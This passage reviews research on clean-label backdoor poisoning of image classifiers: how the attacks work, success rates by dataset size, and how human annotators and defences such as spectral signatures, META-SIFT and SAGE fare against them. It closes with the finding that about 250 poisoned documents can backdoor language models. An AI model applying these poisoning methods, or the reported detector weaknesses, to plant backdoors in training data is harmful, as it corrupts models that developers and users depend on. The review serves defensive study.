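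Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that the attack had a success rate of only 2% on networks pre-trained on a different dataset, CIFAR-100, and then adapted to CIFAR-10. The original attack was designed for networks trained from scratch, so this result limits where the attack is useful but does not contradict the earlier results. The limit is substantial because many developers start from a pre-trained network.

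### Why a percentage is a poor measure of the attacker's budget

Papers on poisoning usually state how much an attacker can alter as a percentage of the training data. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether this makes attacks comparable. They kept the poisoned share at 1% and increased the size of the training set:

| Poisoned images | Training images | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 6% |
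| 50 | 5,000 | 10% |
| 200 | 20,000 | 4% |
| 300 | 30,000 | 30% |
| 400 | 40,000 | 68% |
| 500 | 50,000 | 92% |

The last row repeats the conditions of the 86% result, and the difference between the two is small enough to be due to chance in samples of this size. Poisoning 1% of the data can therefore fail almost completely or succeed almost every time, depending on the dataset's size. Another attack in the comparison became less successful as the dataset grew, falling from 100% with 5 poisoned images to 26% with 500. A study that used a small dataset would rank the two attacks in the opposite order from one that used a large dataset, even if both poisoned 1% of the data.

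The experiment shows that a percentage alone is not enough to describe an attack, and that "1% poisoned" may describe very different attacks in different papers. It does not show that the number of poisoned images is the right measure, because that number and the size of the training set rose together.

A label-consistent attacker can use only images of the target class, so in a dataset with 1,000 classes of equal size, poisoning 10% of one class amounts to only 0.01% of the data. To estimate how large a share of a class one attacker might control, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted where the first 100 results came from. The largest single source supplied between 5 images, for frogs, and 14, for dogs. The 6% of a class that Turner and colleagues needed for their faint trigger is within this range, but the attacker would have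 to control one of the most prominent sources, or several smaller ones.

### BackdoorBench and the four-corner trigger

Wu, Chen and colleagues also ran eight attacks, including one they call "label consistent", on four datasets and five types of network in the original *BackdoorBench* study. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, or 2,500 images, the label-consistent attack failed to plant a backdoor in one of the networks, an EfficientNet-B3. This probably has more to do with the network than with the attack, since the network was only 64.69% accurate when trained on clean data, against 93.90% for the best of the five. Three other attacks also failed on it, including the standard one with wrong labels.

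It is not entirely clear which attack Wu and colleagues tested. They cite the paper by Shafahi and colleagues on targeted poisoning, and the description in their supplement fits a method that matches images to a triggered picture inside the network. But their settings, including 100 steps of projected gradient descent, closely resemble those of Turner and colleagues, and the 2024 version of Wu and colleagues' paper cites Turner and colleagues instead.

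None of this shows how well the four-corner trigger works. The supplement gives the trigger's position for the standard attack but not for the label-consistent one. Even if Wu and colleagues did use a four-corner trigger, they trained their networks in 2022 without augmentation, the condition it was designed for. The evidence that it withstands augmentation still comes from Turner and colleagues' own experiments, on one dataset and one type of network.

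## Can people or filters find correctly labelled poison?

A poisoned image helps the attacker only if nobody removes it before training. Turner and colleagues tested the standard attack, which uses wrong labels, against a simple filter followed by human inspection. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images, which a developer could get from a trusted source or by checking each one thoroughly. They ran this classifier on the full training set and inspected the images with the highest loss. A truck labelled "bird" should have a high loss, because the classifier gives "bird" a low probability.

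With 100 poisoned images among 50,000, the filter's top 300 contained about 20 of them, whereas a random sample of 300 would contain fewer than one on average. The other 80 would probably still be enough to plant the backdoor, since the standard attack needs only about 75, so the filter is better for detecting an attack than for cleaning the data. An inspector who sees 20 mislabelled images with the same pattern in the corner can then search the rest for that pattern.

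Label-consistent images may also rank high by loss, because they are designed to be hard to classify, but the inspector sees a plausible picture of the right kind of object. Turner and colleagues poisoned the airplane class with 300 images from each of their two methods. They looked at the 20 poisoned images from each method that had the highest loss and found none that was clearly mislabelled. Most of the images at the top of the ranking were ordinary, unaltered photographs, so a high loss alone gives an inspector little reason to reject a picture.

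This is weak evidence that the images would pass a real inspection, because Turner and colleagues judged their own images and checked only whether the labels looked correct. Another inspector might have disagreed with a few of the labels or been suspicious of the trigger patterns in the corners.

### Professional inspectors

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, ran a much larger test with 48 professional annotators from three data-labelling companies. They built 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, one for each attack, with 100 poisoned images in each set. Three annotators inspected each set. Each annotator saw only one set and judged whether each image was clean and matched its label.

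The annotators were good at finding wrong labels. They missed about 8% of the poisoned images when the attack changed only the label, and about 11% on average across ten attacks that changed both the label and the image. Across five attacks that changed the image but left the label correct, they missed over 86%, compared with the 90% that someone would miss by flagging a tenth of the images at random.

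They also flagged about 9% of the clean images. If that rate applied to the correctly labelled sets, an annotator would have flagged around 96 images, at most 14 of them poisoned. A developer who discarded all 96 would lose at least 82 clean images and keep most of the poisoned ones.

The appendix confirms that the five attacks included Turner and colleagues' attack, along with Hidden Trigger and three versions of *Narcissus*. But Zeng and colleagues give only the average for the group. If the annotators missed every poisoned image from the other four attacks, they could have caught 70% of Turner and colleagues' images and still missed 86% on average. The appendix also does not give the amplitude of the trigger, which could greatly affect how easily an inspector would notice it. The study is therefore good evidence that people struggle to spot correctly labelled poison in general, but weaker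 evidence about this attack.

All the pictures were also tiny, at 32 by 32 pixels. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether people would do better with larger ones. It seems possible, since a larger picture gives an inspector more detail to check.

### What automatic defences look for

Many automatic defences look for traces that poisoned images leave inside a trained network. A well-known example is spectral signatures, which Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Madry introduced in 2018. It works in four steps:

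1. The developer trains a network on the suspect data.
2. For all the images with one label, the developer records the activations in a late layer. Each image gives a list of numbers, $h_i$.
3. The developer calculates the average list, $\bar{h}$, and finds the direction $v$ along which the lists vary most.
4. The developer scores each image by its distance from the average along that direction, and removes the images with the highest scores.

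$$\text{score}_i = \big((h_i - \bar{h}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

If the network responds strongly to the trigger, the poisoned images should form a group apart from the clean ones, and the direction towards that group should account for much of the variation. Activation clustering uses a similar idea, splitting the activations of each class into two groups and treating the smaller group as poisoned. SPECTRE refines spectral signatures by estimating the average and the spread in a way that outliers distort less.

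A defence called inverse self-paced learning instead examines how the images affect the model's accuracy. It assumes that training on poisoned images does not improve accuracy on clean ones.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested these defences on CIFAR-10 in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, which Madry co-wrote. They measured accuracy on test images with the trigger added. A model without a backdoor should score about 86% or 87%, and a lower score means the trigger still works. The percentages in the column headings are the poison ratios they report.

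| Defence | Standard attack (1.5%) | Label-consistent, with adversarial perturbation (5%) | Label-consistent, without adversarial perturbation (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 42% | 52% |
| Activation clustering | 20% | 51% | 57% |
| SPECTRE | 20% | 51% | 52% |
| Spectral signatures | 31% | 86% | 72% |
| Inverse self-paced learning | 86% | 86% | 71% |

Correct labels help hide the attack from people, but they did not protect it from these defences in the same way. Spectral signatures did little against the standard attack but almost completely removed the label-consistent one with perturbed images. The comparison is not quite fair because the label-consistent attacks were weaker to begin with, but it is no evidence that correct labels make poison harder for software to find.

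Inverse self-paced learning worked very well against perturbed images, even though Khaddaj and colleagues warn that clean-label attacks can break the defence's central assumption, since a correctly labelled bird may still teach the network something about birds. It did worse when the attacker left out the adversarial perturbation, perhaps because those images were more useful for learning the class.

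Other tests of the same ideas had different results. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) applied spectral signatures to their own attack, in which the training images have correct labels and contain no trigger. The poisoned class had 900 images, 100 of them poisoned. They identified this class for the defence and had it remove 135 images. Removing 135 at random would have caught about 15 poisoned images. They ran ten trials, each with a different pair of classes. The defence caught no poisoned images in eight trials, and caught 8 and 55 in the other two.

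Zeng and colleagues reversed the spectral method to pick the images least likely to be poisoned. Against Turner and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10, the selection contained two thirds more poison than a random selection. A much cruder method, which compares the pixels of each image with the average of its class, cut the poison to a fifth of the random level, but it did no better than random against *Narcissus*. So a developer who does not know which attack to expect has no good way to choose between such methods.

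Zeng and colleagues could make this comparison only on CIFAR-10, because the attack did not work elsewhere. With 10% of the target class poisoned, its success rate was 99.98% on CIFAR-10 but only 6% on traffic signs, 33% on faces and between 5% and 8% on three small subsets of ImageNet. They used the settings of the original attacks without adapting them to each dataset, so an attacker who adapted them might do better. Still, the attack seems to depend heavily on the data Turner and colleagues designed it for.

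### The need for clean examples

Many defences require a set of images known to be clean, and can fail if the set contains even a little poison. Zeng and colleagues tested a detector that learns from 100 clean images and normally finds 99.95% of the poisoned images in a standard attack. When they replaced one of the 100 with a poisoned image, the detector found only 3%. Professional annotators miss most correctly labelled poison, so a developer cannot rely on them to assemble a clean set.

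Their method, META-SIFT, is meant to solve this problem by dividing the data into two parts so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. A model trained only on clean images should have a high loss on poisoned ones, so the division that produces the highest loss should be one that separates the two. Trying every division would take far too long, so the method learns a weight for each image and keeps the images with the highest weights.

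In every successful attack tested on CIFAR-10, the 1,000 images that META-SIFT selected were all clean, even with 40% of the target class poisoned. It failed at 50%, because the method relies on most images being clean. It can reliably select only up to about 5% of a dataset, which is enough to support another defence but not to train a good model.

### When a trigger is just another feature

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that all detection methods face a basic difficulty beyond their individual weaknesses. A backdoor trigger is a pattern that makes a network more likely to choose a certain class, but so is every useful feature in the data. Without some assumption about what clean images look like or what the attacker has done, a method cannot distinguish the trigger from those features.

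They illustrate this by pasting computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet and leaving the labels unchanged. Networks trained on the altered dataset tended to classify other things in hats as cats. This is a backdoor, but cats in hats could easily occur in an unpoisoned dataset, and a detector that removed them would also have to remove many other unusual but genuine pictures.

Some triggers work even when nobody has tampered with the training data, so there is no poison to find. For example, adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 image makes a prediction of "deer" more likely.

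By this argument, no detector can work for every possible trigger, but one may still catch a particular trigger. Very few clean photographs have the same black-and-white pattern in the corner, for example, so a developer may reasonably treat that pattern as suspicious. But this relies on an assumption about clean data, and an attacker who knows the assumption can choose a trigger consistent with it.

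Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define strength by what happens when the training set gains one more example with the feature:

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

Here $g(k)$ is how well the model does, on average, on an example with the feature when the training set contains $k$ other examples with it. One more photograph of a rare dog breed helps the model a lot with that breed, but one more photograph with grass in it makes hardly any difference. An effective trigger must be strong in this sense for some $k$, because the model responds to it poorly when trained without any poisoned images and well when trained with all of them.

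To find the strongest feature without knowing what it is, they trained 100,000 small networks for each experiment, most of them on random halves of the data. From the results, they estimated how much each training image affects the model's output on every other image. They then searched for groups of images that strongly reinforce one another and removed the 10% of the training set most often found in such groups. In all eight experiments, including four with label-consistent attacks, accuracy on images with the trigger returned to between 83% and 85%. Accuracy on clean images fell by roughly two or three percentage points.

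The assumption can fail when there is too much poison. In one experiment with the standard attack, half of the data already contained so many poisoned images that adding another had no effect, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on random samples of 30% of the data fixed this, but a developer would not normally know that the problem had occurred. Training 100,000 networks is also infeasible for a large model.

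Other researchers have looked for guarantees that hold whatever the trigger looks like. A developer can train many models on separate parts of the data and let them vote, so that each poisoned image affects only one vote. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that each model then learns from much less data, so a developer who wants good accuracy can protect against only a small number of poisoned images.

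### Starting from two confirmed poisons

A defence from October 2026 makes use of poison that somebody has already found. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, start with 22 images from the suspect dataset that an expert has examined closely. On CIFAR-10 these are two clean images from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisoned images. A separate network, trained on a different dataset, turns every image into a list of numbers, and the method compares each remaining training image with the 22:

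$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}} \, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

In this formula, $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between training image $i$ and verified image $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 if the verified image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. τ controls how much more weight the closest matches get. The result estimates the probability that image $i$ is poisoned, and the method removes the image if this estimate is at least 0.5.

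Suppose an image is equally similar to all 22. The estimate is then 2/22, or 9%. If its similarity is 0.9 to the two poisoned images and 0.6 to the twenty clean ones, and τ is 13, the estimate rises to 83%. (The similarities are made up for illustration.)

Han and colleagues tested the method on four backdoor attacks with correct labels, each poisoning 10% of one CIFAR-10 class. Three were versions of Nguyen and colleagues' attack on hard images, each with a different trigger.

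| Attack | Success rate without defence | Success rate with SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 13% |
| Hard images, corner patch | 90% | 27% |
| Hard images, blended picture | 94% | 46% |
| Hard images, wave pattern | 94% | 34% |

Accuracy on clean images fell by 2.4 percentage points for *Narcissus* and by at most 0.5 for the others. Another recent defence, FLARE, cut the success rates of the three hard-image attacks to 10% or less, but it removed so much data that the models were only about 46% to 55% accurate. SAGE is the better compromise, though a backdoor that works on a third or almost half of all images is still serious.

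The method did better against targeted poisoning, which has no trigger. In every CIFAR-10 test, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average. It removed no more than 2% of the training set, although up to half of the removed images were clean.

SAGE's need for two confirmed poisons is awkward, because a developer who has them already knows that somebody has attacked the dataset, and the annotator study suggests that ordinary inspection will seldom find them. SAGE is therefore most useful after an incident, when an investigation has found a few poisons and the developer wants to find the rest. It also needs clean examples from every class. When Han and colleagues picked the clean examples at random in tests on targeted poisoning, SAGE wrongly removed between 1,500 and 2,200 clean images, compared with about 200 for a balanced set.

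They did not test Turner and colleagues' attack or an attacker who knows about the defence. Such an attacker could make the poisoned images less similar to one another, so finding two of them would reveal less about the others.

### What later attacks kept and changed

Later attacks have mostly kept the correct labels and tried to get rid of the visible trigger or the distorted images.

Hidden Trigger keeps the trigger pattern out of the training data. Saha and colleagues make images that look like the target class but, in the network's internal features, resemble images with the trigger. This is closer to the targeted poisoning of Shafahi and colleagues than to using hard-to-learn images. Saha and colleagues tested it mainly on pre-trained networks.

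*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2022) extended the hidden trigger to networks trained from scratch. Altering 1% of the training images gave a success rate of 85% on CIFAR-10, although the backdoor works only on images from one chosen class. Souri, Fowl and colleagues also found that the attack works better when it alters images with a large influence on training, which is similar to Turner and colleagues' reasoning about hard images.

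*Narcissus* changes the trigger instead of making the image harder to classify. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the attacker searches for a pattern that already pushes a classifier strongly towards the target class, and needs only images of that class and unrelated public data.

Nguyen and colleagues also use images that are hard to learn, but they select existing hard images instead of perturbing images to make them hard. This avoids the distortion that perturbation causes. They suggest combining the two approaches in future work.

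Souri and colleagues criticise Turner and colleagues' trigger as clearly visible, and write that the attack fails when the patch is too faint to notice. The second claim is too strong, because a trigger with an amplitude of 16 worked with 300 images in the original experiments. Neither paper tested whether independent inspectors would notice that trigger.

### Language models

Language models usually learn from unlabelled text, so the nearest equivalent of a correctly labelled example is a passage that looks acceptable to whoever screens the data.

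In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents, about 250, could plant a simple backdoor in language models of very different sizes. The larger models had trained on far more clean text, so the poison made up a much smaller share of their data. This supports the earlier warning against measuring an attacker's budget as a percentage. The backdoor made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and the poisoned documents contained gibberish too. The attack shares part of Turner and colleagues' mechanism, because only the trigger helps the model predict what comes next, but a person who read the documents would see that something was wrong, as they would with mislabelled images.
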